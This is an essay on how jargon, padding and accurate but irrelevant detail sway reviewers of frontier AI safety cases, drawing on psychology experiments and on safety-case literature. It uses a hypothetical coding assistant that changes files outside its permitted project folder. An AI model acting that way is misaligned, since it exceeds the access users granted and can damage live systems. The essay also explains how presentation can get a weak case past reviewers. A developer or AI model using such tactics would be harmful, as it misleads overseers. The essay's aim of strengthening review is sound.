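# How presentation affects regulators' evaluation of AI safety cases

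## What safety cases are and who reviews them

A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The organisation that builds the system writes it, usually before a major decision such as whether to open a plant or release a product, and someone else decides whether to believe it. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have produced safety cases for decades. Since 2024, researchers and companies have proposed them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The reviewer of an AI safety case may be an official or a board member with no training in machine learning, who cannot check the technical content directly and must rely mostly on the document.

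It is an open question how much a reviewer's verdict depends on the evidence in a safety case and how much on the document's vocabulary, length and appearance. No published experiment appears to have asked regulators to judge AI safety cases that varied in presentation. The nearest evidence comes from other people who judge technical material, such as lay readers, courts, clinicians, auditors and engineers.

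### A small example

Suppose a company sells an AI coding assistant that edits files on a customer's computer, and worries that it will change files outside the project folder the user has opened, such as the settings file for a live database. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The company's case would go roughly as follows.

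The claim, which states the objective as something true or false, is that the assistant will change an outside file in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions. The scope is version 2.1 of the assistant, on desktop computers. The evidence is a log of 60,000 test sessions in which no outside file changed. To connect the log to the claim, the argument must show that the test sessions resemble customers' sessions, that the log records every file change, and that the number of sessions is large enough. The last step is arithmetic. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 60,000 sessions is (1 − p)^60,000, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3 in 60,000. So at 95% confidence the rate is no higher than 1 in 20,000, half the claimed limit.

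A safety case needs an argument as well as evidence such as a log. Buhl and colleagues insist that it must explain why its information gives enough assurance, which neither a collection of relevant documents nor a checklist of good practice does. Practitioners often draw the argument as a diagram, but the reasoning is the same in prose.

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, or a step in a safety argument, might fail. For example, none of the test projects contained symbolic links, which are shortcuts that make a folder elsewhere on the disk look as if it were inside the project, but a third of customers' sessions involve projects that do. The step "the test sessions resemble customers' sessions" therefore fails, even if the log is accurate and the arithmetic is correct. If the failure rate in sessions without links is as high as the tests allow, the claim holds only if the assistant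 fails in fewer than about 1 in 5,000 of the sessions with links, and the company has no data on those sessions.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0. Under this method, such a doubt, or defeater, leaves the claim and every claim that rests on it unsupported until the company resolves it. The company can refute the defeater, for example by testing projects with links and finding no escapes. If the tests confirm the doubt, the company must change the assistant or the argument.

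Real cases have many more steps than this one, and the doubt from each step compounds. Barrett and colleagues found that, in a seven-element fragment of a case about cyber misuse, 95% confidence in the fragment's claim required 99.3% confidence in each element (0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95, if the elements are independent). Small errors of judgement compound in the same way. A reviewer who assigns 99.3% confidence to each of seven steps when each deserved 93% will report 95% confidence in a claim that merits about 60%. If fluent presentation makes a reader slightly more confident at every step, the reader may not notice any single increase.

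### From reactors to language models

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. The change was part of a move away from detailed rules. The regulator would set goals, and the operator, who knew the plant better, would show how it had met them. Other British industries followed after disasters: offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and most recently high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Aviation, defence and self-driving cars now use safety cases too.

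Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but concede that industries adopt them on face validity and that robust evidence of their effectiveness is lacking. Buhl and colleagues add that practitioners mostly consider them effective, which is some evidence, although practitioners also write the safety cases. The best-known warning is the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which highlighted how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. Buhl and colleagues conclude from this and similar episodes that a capable review body is essential for catching errors and confirmation bias.

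In March 2024, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues) sorted the arguments a frontier AI developer could make into four kinds: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system behaves reliably even though it could do harm, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, made safety cases part of its research agenda that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind added them to their safety policies.

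Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think much was lost when safety cases moved from older industries to frontier AI. In the older industries, developers build the case alongside the design from the start, and the operator keeps revising it until the system retires. Safety cases in frontier AI, they argue, mostly rest on whether tests on a finished model found problems. They also point to one published template that puts evidence directly under a claim of no risk from novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two. This objection matters particularly for reviewers, because a case that relies on the absence of bad test results depends on what the tests left out, and a reader can find an omission like the missing symbolic links only by asking what the argument needed.

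Developers have since moved closer to the full form, at least on paper. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) said that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

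### Who reads them

In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator receives the result. Sometimes the regulator is both reviewer and decision-maker. The reviewer must judge whether the smaller claims together establish the objective and whether the evidence bears on them, and must verify some of that evidence, for instance by rerunning a test. This work is demanding, and Buhl and colleagues say a review body would ideally have expertise in both AI and risk assessment, enough time, and access to the model itself.

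Barrett and colleagues distinguish readers with safety-engineering duties, who work at the developer or for an outside auditor, from the executives at a developer or regulator who make the final decision. For the executives, they recommend plain English, visual summaries and perhaps a one-page version of the safety case. They also suggest a "sentencing statement", in which the evaluator records a judgement and the doubts explored in reaching it. An executive who relies on this material is judging a summary of someone else's argument, and whoever writes the summary decides what to emphasise. Barrett and colleagues recognise this risk and ask that the summary stay true to the original.

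OpenAI's guidelines for training runs show how varied a safety case's reviewers can be, even for one company. According to a Chinese press account by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague from another team first looks for flaws in the case and writes an objection report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run. The case is also open to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, and auditors get enough access to verify it. The chief scientist can presumably follow the technical argument unaided, but a board committee may well need help. Buhl and colleagues note that reviewers who are more independent, such as an ethics board, tend to have less time and less hands-on experience with the models. Google DeepMind has comparable bodies, including an AGI Safety Council,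 according to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a forum post comparing company policies.

Regulators are independent but often lack the staff to review safety cases. Barrett and colleagues report a gap in technical skills among government decision-makers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and other EU states. At a workshop, British regulators from several industries consistently said they had too few technical experts and struggled to recruit people with a background in AI. In the United States, fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went to work for the government.

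These claims are second-hand and date from early 2025 or before, so they do not establish how agencies are staffed in late 2026. They also measure review capacity only loosely, because the workshop covered regulators in general and an agency can review a safety case well with a few good engineers and no recent PhDs. Buhl and colleagues note that several governments had by then set up AI safety institutes to build expertise. Still, more reviewers will probably be needed as legal duties take effect. OpenAI (2026) already ties a public governance framework to Californian and EU requirements.

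### The presentation effect

Take two versions of one safety case, A and B, that contain the same evidence and differ only in form. Give each to a separate group of comparable reviewers, and score every reviewer 1 for accepting the case and 0 for rejecting it. Then

presentation effect = mean acceptance of version B − mean acceptance of version A.

Barrett and colleagues mention that patients can be more willing to take a drug when it is described as having a 90% chance of no side effects than when it is described as having a 10% chance of side effects, although the two descriptions mean the same thing.

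For the coding assistant, version A is the safety case set out above, and version B adds two accurate paragraphs on architecture. The first explains that the assistant is a transformer (the standard neural-network design for language models) with 128 specialised subnetworks, eight of which process any given fragment of text. The second describes how the software cuts text into fragments and how the learning rate fell during training. If, to use invented numbers, 50 of 100 reviewers accept version A and 62 of another 100 accept version B, the presentation effect is 0.12, or 12 percentage points. Because the effect is a difference between averages, it can hide changes in individual decisions. If the new paragraphs lead ten reviewers to accept a case they would have rejected and ten others to reject a case they would have accepted, the effect is zero.

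The added paragraphs are irrelevant detail, meaning accurate material that doesn't change the probability of the claim under review. If C is the claim, E is the evidence already in the case and D is the detail, then P(C | E, D) = P(C | E). For example, an assistant that changes outside files is just as likely to have 128 subnetworks as one that never does.

Architecture can still matter in a safety case. Buhl and colleagues rightly place it in the scope section, since a reviewer has to know which system the case covers and whether next month's version still falls under it. It can also be evidence. If the company had tested an earlier model and claimed that the results carry over because the new one has the same design, the paragraph about subnetworks would bear on that claim, and a reviewer who skipped it would be careless. Nobody can judge whether a passage is relevant until the developer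 has stated the claim it is meant to support. If the claim is vague ("the assistant is built to a high standard of safety"), almost any technical paragraph looks relevant.

Padding is irrelevant detail added to a submission, whether or not anyone meant to mislead. It differs from false statements and omitted evidence. If the company ran 6,000 test sessions and wrote 60,000, the statement is false, and an auditor with the log can catch it. If a pilot study found the assistant overwriting outside files and the company left the study out, evidence is omitted, and even a flawless reader of the document would reach the wrong verdict. When a document is only padded, everything in it is true and nothing is missing, so a flawless reader with unlimited time would reach the same verdict as without the padding. Any change in the verdict therefore comes from how real readers handle the text. In practice,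 padding can be hard to distinguish from omission, because a reviewer with one afternoon may never reach a defeater disclosed on page 140 of a padded document.

A presentation effect can reflect better reviewing. Suppose version B only moves the description of the test projects to the first page, where more reviewers notice that none of the projects contained links. Fewer reviewers then accept the safety case, so the effect is negative even though the reviewing has improved.

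Reviewers are sometimes right to be swayed by good writing, because people who understand a system tend to describe it clearly. If half of all teams are competent, and competent teams produce a clear document 60% of the time and weak teams 30%, then a clear document should raise a reviewer's probability that the team is competent from 50% to 67%. This matters when the reviewer has to take a claim on trust, such as that the log records every file change, and much less when the reviewer can check the evidence. But if weak teams can also reach 60% by hiring a good editor or having a language model rewrite their documents, a clear document leaves the probability at 50%.

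This makes any experiment harder to interpret. A reviewer who accepts the version with the architecture paragraphs might be swayed by the technical detail itself, or might infer that people who know their model this well probably tested it properly. That inference is weak here, since understanding transformer design is little evidence of understanding file permissions, but it is not absurd. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could tell every reviewer that the same team ran the tests and that an outside editor prepared the document.

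## How jargon makes a weak explanation seem stronger

Psychologists have studied a smaller version of this problem since at least 2008, using explanations of a sentence or two instead of whole safety cases. Their weak explanations are usually circular, meaning that they restate what they were meant to explain. The researchers add jargon to them, using specialist vocabulary that the reader cannot interpret. Most participants were students or paid online volunteers, and none of the experiments below tested regulators.

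### Irrelevant neuroscience

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) wrote a good and a bad explanation for each of 18 findings from psychology. One finding is the curse of knowledge, where people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know than when they judge what they know themselves. This is circular because it only restates the mistake.

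Each explanation, good or bad, also had a version with neuroscience added. For the curse of knowledge, this version added that brain scans link the effect to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. That locates the effect in the brain but doesn't explain why people misjudge what others know. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018) note in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* that the added text mainly restated the finding in neuroscientific terms, and that expert neuroscientists agreed it did not explain why the finding occurs.

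Three groups (81 novices, 22 students taking a cognitive neuroscience class, and 48 neuroscience experts) rated how satisfying the explanations were on a scale from −3 to +3. All three groups preferred the good explanations to the bad ones. But novices found the bad explanations more satisfying when they contained irrelevant neuroscience, while their ratings of the good explanations did not change. The students also rated the bad explanations higher when neuroscience was present, and the effect was larger than for the novices. The experts did not rate the bad explanations higher when neuroscience was added, and they found the good explanations less satisfying with it.

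Twenty-two students are too few to show that an introductory course makes people more susceptible. But these students knew more about the subject than the novices did and were still susceptible. An official who has taken a short course on machine learning may resemble these students more than the experts.

The versions with neuroscience were also longer, so readers might have preferred them for their length. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, separated the two effects by trimming the explanations with neuroscience and padding the ones without it. They tested 204 undergraduates and 177 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Explanations with neuroscience received an average rating of 0.34, compared with 0.11 for those without it. Long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12. The two effects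 were independent and about equal in size. The quality of the explanation had roughly three times as large an effect as either, with good explanations averaging 0.58 and bad ones −0.13.

In a second experiment, participants saw a good and a bad explanation side by side and chose the more satisfying one, or called them equal. They picked the good one in 63.5% of trials when neither contained neuroscience and in 72.0% when both did. This fell to 51.7% when only the bad explanation contained neuroscience, and undergraduates accounted for most of this drop. One participant preferred an explanation that "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff". Another correctly objected that the neuroscience "just states where the processing is occurring".

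The result of the third experiment in the 2015 paper is harder to explain by jargon. Some participants read explanations with plain words such as "brain scans" and "visual area", and others read explanations with technical terms such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe". Both kinds impressed readers more than explanations with no neuroscience, but the technical terms impressed them no more than the plain ones. It seems that even familiar words can impress readers if they appear to point to an underlying cause.

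Work on other sciences supports this reading. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor describe an earlier experiment in which they added irrelevant language from the next more fundamental science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological. Ratings rose across the sciences, though somewhat more when they added neuroscience to explanations in psychology. If people expect good explanations to come from a more fundamental level, a paragraph on a model's internal architecture might seem to them a good explanation of how the model behaves, but these experiments didn't include explanations of AI.

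### When jargon helps an explanation

Other research had found that jargon makes text harder to understand and sometimes less persuasive. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) tried to reconcile the two sets of findings. Their first three experiments, Studies 1A to 1C, used the same three topics: why crystals called wine diamonds form, why some candy gives off light when crushed, and why scented candles would cause bladder cancer. Each study had about 730 participants, recruited through the website Prolific.

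The studies differed in how complete their explanations were. Study 1A used circular ones. Participants read, for instance, that burning scented candles changes how bladder cells replicate and so leads to bladder cancer. Cancer is a change in how cells replicate, so this adds little to the claim that candles cause cancer. Study 1B used a minimal explanation that mentioned "a series of physical, chemical and biological changes" without specifying them. Study 1C used complete explanations. In the candle example, participants read that the candles release dangerous chemicals, which attach to our genetic material and damage it, so that cells replicate out of control.

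Each participant read one explanation in plain words, one with jargon added, and one with jargon replacing plain words so that the length stayed the same. In the circular candle explanation, the added jargon was the phrase "specifically, changing base excision repair". Base excision repair is one way cells repair their DNA, but the sentence contains no account of how candle smoke would interfere with it.

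Participants rated satisfaction from 1 (not at all satisfying) to 7 (very satisfying), and comprehensibility on a similar seven-point scale. The table shows the average satisfaction rating for the plain version and Cruz and Lombrozo's estimate of how many points jargon added or subtracted.

| Explanation | Satisfaction, plain version | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replacing plain words | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon replacing plain words |
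|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular (1A) | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Minimal (1B) | 3.91 | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete (1C) | 4.40 | −0.08 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

The −0.10 change in comprehensibility for circular explanations and the −0.02 and −0.08 changes in satisfaction are too small to distinguish from zero. Jargon therefore raised satisfaction only when the explanation was circular, and it never made an explanation easier to understand.

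Without jargon, the complete explanations scored 1.59 points higher than the circular ones. With jargon added to both, the difference was 0.83, so readers distinguished real explanations from empty ones about half as well. This comparison is rough because different people took part in each study. Jargon made the circular explanations less unsatisfying, but they still averaged about 3.5, which is below the midpoint of the scale and below even the minimal explanations without jargon. Whether a shift of this size changes a decision depends on how close the reader already was to approving.

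### Filling the gap

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers of a circular explanation first notice that something is missing. These readers then see a term they do not understand, roughly where the missing step should be, and assume that the term names the step. The explanation now seems to have fewer gaps, so they find it more satisfying, although they understand it no better. A complete explanation has few gaps to fill, so jargon only makes it harder to read.

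Study 2A tested this by having 1,014 people rate how satisfying an explanation was and how large its gaps were. Adding jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.80 points but barely changed satisfaction with complete ones (−0.04). It also made the gaps seem smaller, more so in circular explanations than in complete ones.

Cruz and Lombrozo then used mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate judgement, here the perceived gap, and a part that does not. For circular explanations, real jargon raised satisfaction by 0.48 points through perceived gaps and by 0.37 points otherwise, so perceived gaps accounted for a little over half of its effect.

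Study 2B replaced the technical terms with invented words, made by rearranging the letters of the real ones, because readers might have learned something from the real terms. Even someone who knows no biology can see the word "repair" in "base excision repair" and guess that a fault in it would be bad. In an explanation of why food waste produces greenhouse gases, "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" became "dryholysis and egenacidosis". Readers still found the circular explanations more satisfying with the invented words than without them. This time perceived gaps accounted for 0.32 points of the effect, and the remaining 0.10 was too small to distinguish from zero.

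Study 2C moved the test closer to everyday reading. Its 1,012 participants judged a mock social media post, and the researchers removed any fragment that could still carry meaning, so that "base excision repair" became "bensatonicity". Jargon lowered the perceived gap by 0.44 points, and each additional point of perceived gap went with a drop of 0.65 in satisfaction. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect:

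0.44 × 0.65 ≈ 0.29 points.

The direct effect was zero. Meaningless words improved the participants' opinion of the post even though they had read it twice, the second time with an instruction to pay close attention.

However, invented words had at most about half the effect of real jargon. The comparison is loose because the studies had different participants and Study 2C used a different format, but it suggests that real terms also work in some other way. Readers may infer some meaning from them, correctly or not, or may trust the terms because they have seen them before.

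The mediation results also have a general weakness because the same person answered the question about gaps just before the question about satisfaction. Someone who liked the explanation for any reason might have reported small gaps and high satisfaction, and the analysis would look much the same. Later experiments in the series provide better support, because tasks that exposed the gap reduced the advantage of jargon.

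#### Trust in the source

Readers' trust in experts does not seem to fully explain why jargon makes circular explanations more satisfying. In Study 2A, jargon made the source seem more expert for both circular and complete explanations (more so for circular ones), but it raised satisfaction only for circular ones. If satisfaction simply followed perceived expertise, it should have risen for complete explanations too.

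This argument rules out the simplest version of the expertise account, but not a more careful one. Cruz and Lombrozo point out that a reader of a complete explanation can judge whether each step is plausible. Such a reader has less need to think about who wrote it, whereas a reader of a circular explanation has almost nothing else to judge it by. Inferred expertise could therefore matter a great deal for circular explanations and hardly at all for complete ones.

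The gap account also has trouble explaining the results for the minimal explanations in Study 1B. "A series of physical, chemical and biological changes" leaves out nearly everything a curious reader would want to know, yet adding jargon did not make it seem stronger. Perhaps readers did not notice the gap because the sentence read like a description of a mechanism. Study 1B did not measure whether readers noticed gaps, so this is a guess.

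Being satisfied by a word one does not understand can be reasonable. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that people may treat jargon as a placeholder for knowledge that others in their community have. In Studies 1A to 1C, jargon also made readers more inclined to consult an expert before deciding whether the explanation was true. That is sensible if an expert is available, but a reviewer at an agency without technical staff may never learn what the jargon stands for.

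### Evidence that narrows the claim

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, reported a less tidy pattern. For their online study, they registered their predictions in advance and adapted the original 18 items from 2008. The 430 participants ranged from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience, and each rated up to four explanations. (The same paper reports a classroom experiment with students.)

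Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings among people with less expertise. The boost shrank as expertise grew and, according to the statistical model's coefficients, disappeared somewhere between a degree in natural sciences and a doctorate in neuroscience. For someone with a general university degree, as many officials have, the model's boost from irrelevant neuroscience was a little over half the boost from a real explanation. But the boost from irrelevant neuroscience was not reliably larger for bad explanations than for good ones, which counts against the idea that jargon specifically helps weak explanations. The best-fitting models in the 2015 follow-up also had no interaction between irrelevant neuroscience and explanation quality.

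Väth and colleagues planned for 1,000 participants but ran out of time. Detecting an interaction of this kind takes many more ratings than detecting a simple difference, so their failure to find one is only moderate evidence against it. They also put the neuroscience in a separate sentence, whereas Cruz and Lombrozo usually inserted the jargon into the sentence that failed to explain. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins had noticed a weak neuroscience effect for one item that also put the neuroscience in a separate sentence, and several of their participants complained that it had no connection to the finding. Jargon may pass for the missing step in an explanation only when it appears where that step should be, but no experiment described here deliberately varied its position.

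In the online study, differences between the 18 original topics were also about as large as the difference between good and bad explanations, so the choice of topics could explain part of the result in an experiment with only three or five, like those of Cruz and Lombrozo. The broader effect looks more secure. A meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, cited by Väth and colleagues, covered 60 experiments and 13,800 participants and found a mild but highly significant effect of neuroscience on lay readers.

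#### Brain images

The claim that pictures of brains persuade people has much weaker support. An experiment published in 2008 suggested that readers find scientific reasoning more credible when a brain image accompanies it. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins list four later studies that failed to replicate this. However, according to *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction*, one of the four, by Keehner and colleagues, had no condition without a brain image, so it could not test the original claim. The other three failures are still enough to make the claim doubtful. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, reviewed the evidence and found little support for the view that brain images are unduly influential. They also pointed out that an image can persuade people because of the information it contains, which would not be an error.

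One experiment gave participants explanations without neuroscience, with irrelevant neuroscience, or with irrelevant neuroscience and a brain image. The irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings, but adding the image did not raise them further. According to an article published by the radio station KNKX (2013), images might still matter, perhaps when they are prominent and people have no better basis for judging the research. Even so, a regulator worried about presentation has more reason to look at an explanation's wording than at a brain image beside it.

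#### Prior belief

*The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014) reports an experiment in which participants gave higher ratings to studies with neuroscience only when the conclusion agreed with what they already believed. This is an example of motivated reasoning, the tendency to examine unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence.

Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins object that the experiment had no version without neuroscience. People often rate any study more highly when they like its conclusion, and without that comparison the experiment can't show whether neuroscience increased this bias, reduced it or had no effect. The result does show that a scientific appearance fails to win over readers who dislike the conclusion.

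If motivated reasoning also governs how people fill gaps in an explanation, a reviewer who hopes to approve a product would quickly assume that an unfamiliar term supplies the missing step, while one who distrusts the company would ask what the term means. Combining the two findings this way is a hypothesis, since Cruz and Lombrozo did not choose topics on which their readers had strong views.

### Jurors and judges

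Participants in these experiments had little reason to think hard, since Cruz and Lombrozo paid most of them 70 cents and nothing depended on their answers. Jurors and judges, like regulators, have a duty to weigh the evidence. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, a review of the legal experiments, traces them largely to the earlier findings with ordinary readers.

*Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* describes the results for jurors as mixed. Schweitzer, Saks and colleagues, for example, reported in 2011 that brain images had no impact as evidence in a mens rea defence (an argument that the defendant lacked the state of mind the crime requires). Brain images have mostly failed to sway ordinary readers too, so the result need not mean that the responsibility of judging a defendant made people more careful.

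Evidence that neuroscience does change verdicts would be just as hard to interpret. A scan showing damage to a defendant's brain may be relevant to whether he could form an intention, so a juror who takes it into account may be doing the job properly. The sentence about the frontal lobe in the curse-of-knowledge example is irrelevant, so it shouldn't sway anyone. A fair test of whether a duty to decide changes the effect would give the same irrelevant sentence to people deciding a case and to people rating an explanation, then compare how much it influenced each group. Jury experiments usually use volunteers who play jurors, so their duty is partly imaginary.

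Judges have more practice than jurors at weighing expert testimony, and they often have to give reasons for their decisions. Writing those reasons could help a judge notice that a technical term has explained nothing, though it would help less if the judge can just repeat the term. Results from jurors can't show whether giving reasons helps, because jurors usually deliver a verdict without explaining it.

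The experiments outside court give some reason to doubt that care is enough. Readers in Study 2C were told to concentrate as they reread the post, and the invented words still influenced them. The neuroscience students in the 2008 study presumably cared about the subject, but they did no better than novices. Neither group was deciding whether a defendant would go free, so the evidence is indirect. But if readers go wrong by assuming that an unfamiliar term fills a gap in an explanation, effort will help only when it leads them to question that assumption, which requires some knowledge of the field or someone to ask.

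### A circular safety argument

The rest of this section infers how officials who review safety cases would respond from how lay readers respond to short scientific explanations. In the earlier example, the company has to explain why its coding assistant so rarely changes files outside the project folder. Suppose the company writes that the assistant leaves those files alone because it keeps its changes inside the project. An official with no technical training would probably see that this is circular and ask how the assistant keeps its changes there.

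Suppose the company writes that the assistant leaves outside files alone because "policy-conditioned action selection" keeps its changes inside the project. In machine learning, a policy is whatever rule a system uses to choose its actions, so the phrase applies equally to an assistant that overwrites the settings of a live database. The gap account predicts that the official will find this version more satisfying than the plain one, report fewer gaps in it, and understand it no better.

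A complete argument might state that, before saving a file, the software follows any links to the file's real location and refuses to save if that location is outside the project. Adding jargon to this version should do little except make it harder to read. The plain wording also lets the official ask whether anyone tested the software on projects with symbolic links, the shortcuts missing from the company's tests. If she accepts "policy-conditioned action selection" as the missing step, she has no reason to ask about links. In a safety case, that unasked question may matter more than the extra fraction of a point of satisfaction.

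The prediction might fail for several reasons. Real safety arguments are seldom purely circular, and in Study 1B jargon did not help the minimal explanations, which were vague but not empty. Cruz and Lombrozo think jargon might also compensate for weak evidence or an unspecified mechanism, but they have not tested this. They also expect their results to depend on readers assuming that the jargon is legitimate and relevant. An inspector who has spent years reading submissions from companies with a commercial interest may not assume this.

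The effect of jargon should be easiest to find where no argument links the evidence to the claim, as in the cyberattack template that Feakins and colleagues criticise. A sentence of jargon inserted between the template's evidence and its claim would take the place of the whole argument.

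## What accurate but irrelevant detail does to a judgement

Cruz and Lombrozo argue that jargon makes a circular explanation seem better because readers mistake an unfamiliar term for the missing step. Irrelevant detail can distort a judgement even when the reader understands it. For example, an official can understand that a coding assistant has 128 subnetworks and still give that fact too much weight.

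It is less clear whether the extra weight makes the verdict more or less favourable. Experiments on AI explanations suggest that added detail makes people think better of a system. Older experiments on prediction suggest that it makes people less sure of the conclusion they would otherwise have reached, which would help a bad safety case and harm a good one. Legal scholars also worry that a large enough submission uses up the time an agency needs to check it.

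### An unfair model with a detailed explanation

The experiment closest to a padded safety case is in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026). "Trust junk" is an earlier research group's term for material in an AI explanation that raises trust but has no meaningful connection to the model or its data.

Correll and her or his co-authors' model predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers.

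The data covered 20,000 candidates who took the exam between 1991 and 1997, and included their grades and class rank. The model used neither, and predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass.

The 83 participants, recruited through Prolific, each reviewed eight candidates and judged whether each would pass. A basic group of 28 saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a little about the model's origins, including the prestigious university whose computer scientists had supposedly developed it. A second group of 27 also saw accuracy statistics. A third group of 28 saw all of this plus histograms of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates. All of the information was correct, and none of it revealed the rule.

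| Measure | All the detail | Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 82.6% | 69.5% (other two groups) | 0.0025 |
| Over-reliance (errors that followed the model) | 89.3% | 75.3% (other two groups) | 0.008 |
| Trust in the model (questionnaire score) | 25.3 | 16.8 (basic group) | 0.012 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (questionnaire score) | 34.2 | 26.4 (other two groups) | 0.001 |
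| Perceived fairness across race (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 3.9 (basic group) | 0.035 |

The p-value is the probability of differences at least this large among the three groups if the detail had no effect. Agreement rose by about one candidate in eight. Trust averaged 20.1 in the group that saw only the accuracy statistics, which was not reliably different from the average in either of the other groups.

The fairness results are weaker. Of the four questions participants answered about fairness, only the one about race showed a significant effect (p = 0.035); the p-values for gender, overall bias and overall ethics were 0.48, 0.16 and 0.13. If the detail had no effect and the four answers were independent, at least one p-value would still fall below the usual 0.05 threshold about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). The answers were probably correlated, which changes that figure somewhat, but a single result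 at 0.035 is weak evidence.

Participants' written comments may matter more for a safety reviewer. In the basic group, 12 of 28 people reported a problem with race or gender in the predictions, and 8 of 28 said important information was missing. Both numbers were lower in the groups that saw more information. Only three participants, one in each group, partly identified what drove the predictions, and nobody got it fully right. One participant described the model as fair because "it has no racial or gender bias".

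### Why 93.7% was a bad score

The accuracy statistics included a figure of 93.7%, which sounds good but is lower than the 94.8% a model would have scored by predicting a pass for every candidate in the data.

The unfair model differs from that trivial one only in its predictions for Black men. It gains a correct answer for each Black man who failed and loses one for each who passed:

accuracy = 94.8% + (Black men who failed − Black men who passed) ÷ all candidates.

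Since the model scored 93.7%, Black men who passed must have outnumbered those who failed by 1.1% of all candidates, or roughly 220 people in 20,000. The model scored highly because nearly everyone passes, and its one rule lowered the score. Correll and colleagues gave participants no baseline that would have made this obvious.

The same could happen with the coding assistant. A developer might report that, with a new safeguard, the assistant did not touch outside files in 99.99% of sessions. If the figure was 99.995% without the safeguard, the safeguard has doubled the failure rate. The reported figure is accurate and even relevant, but a reader needs the other figure to know whether the safeguard helped.

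### How far the experiment reaches

The experiment split 83 online volunteers into three groups, so it can give only a rough estimate of any effect, and none of the volunteers had a regulator's duties or time. A more serious problem is that the group given all the detail saw both histograms and similar candidates as well as the accuracy figures, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the amount of detail from the effect of any one item.

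Some of those items were also misleading. The histograms covered features such as grades, which implied that the model used them. Correll and colleagues gave the real exam results of similar candidates instead of the model's predictions, partly to hide that the model would fail every Black man. They also left out statistics that would have exposed the bias. A reader who concluded that the model weighed grades was drawing a natural inference from this selection. Pure padding, such as a paragraph on how software cuts text into fragments, might have a smaller effect.

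The participants had good reason to follow the model, because they judged only about two-thirds of the candidates correctly and its advertised accuracy was 93.7%. But this can't fully explain the rise in agreement, because the rise appeared in the group that saw all the detail, and the group that saw only the accuracy figures had the same reason to follow the model.

The larger study *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how people read such explanations. Its analysis covered 283 participants, who predicted whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. They gave a first answer, saw an AI suggestion that was right in 11 of 15 cases, and then gave a final answer. Some saw no explanation, while others were shown which facts about the student had influenced the suggestion, in coloured highlights, a bar chart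 or a full text.

When the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer, the full text multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 6.5 compared with no explanation (95% confidence interval about 2 to 22). The highlights, which contained the same information, had no reliable effect. Among people who saw the text and had no experience of AI, almost as many switched when the AI was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%). Among those with AI experience, 36.9% switched when it was wrong and 51.1% when it was right.

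Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction inside one explanation, and 87% of the participants who should have followed it did not. They concede that they hid it too well, in the easiest task, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. The study suggests that a long explanation can win over inexperienced readers without helping them tell good advice from bad, but the analysis was exploratory and did not test padding, since the explanations were relevant.

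### The dilution effect

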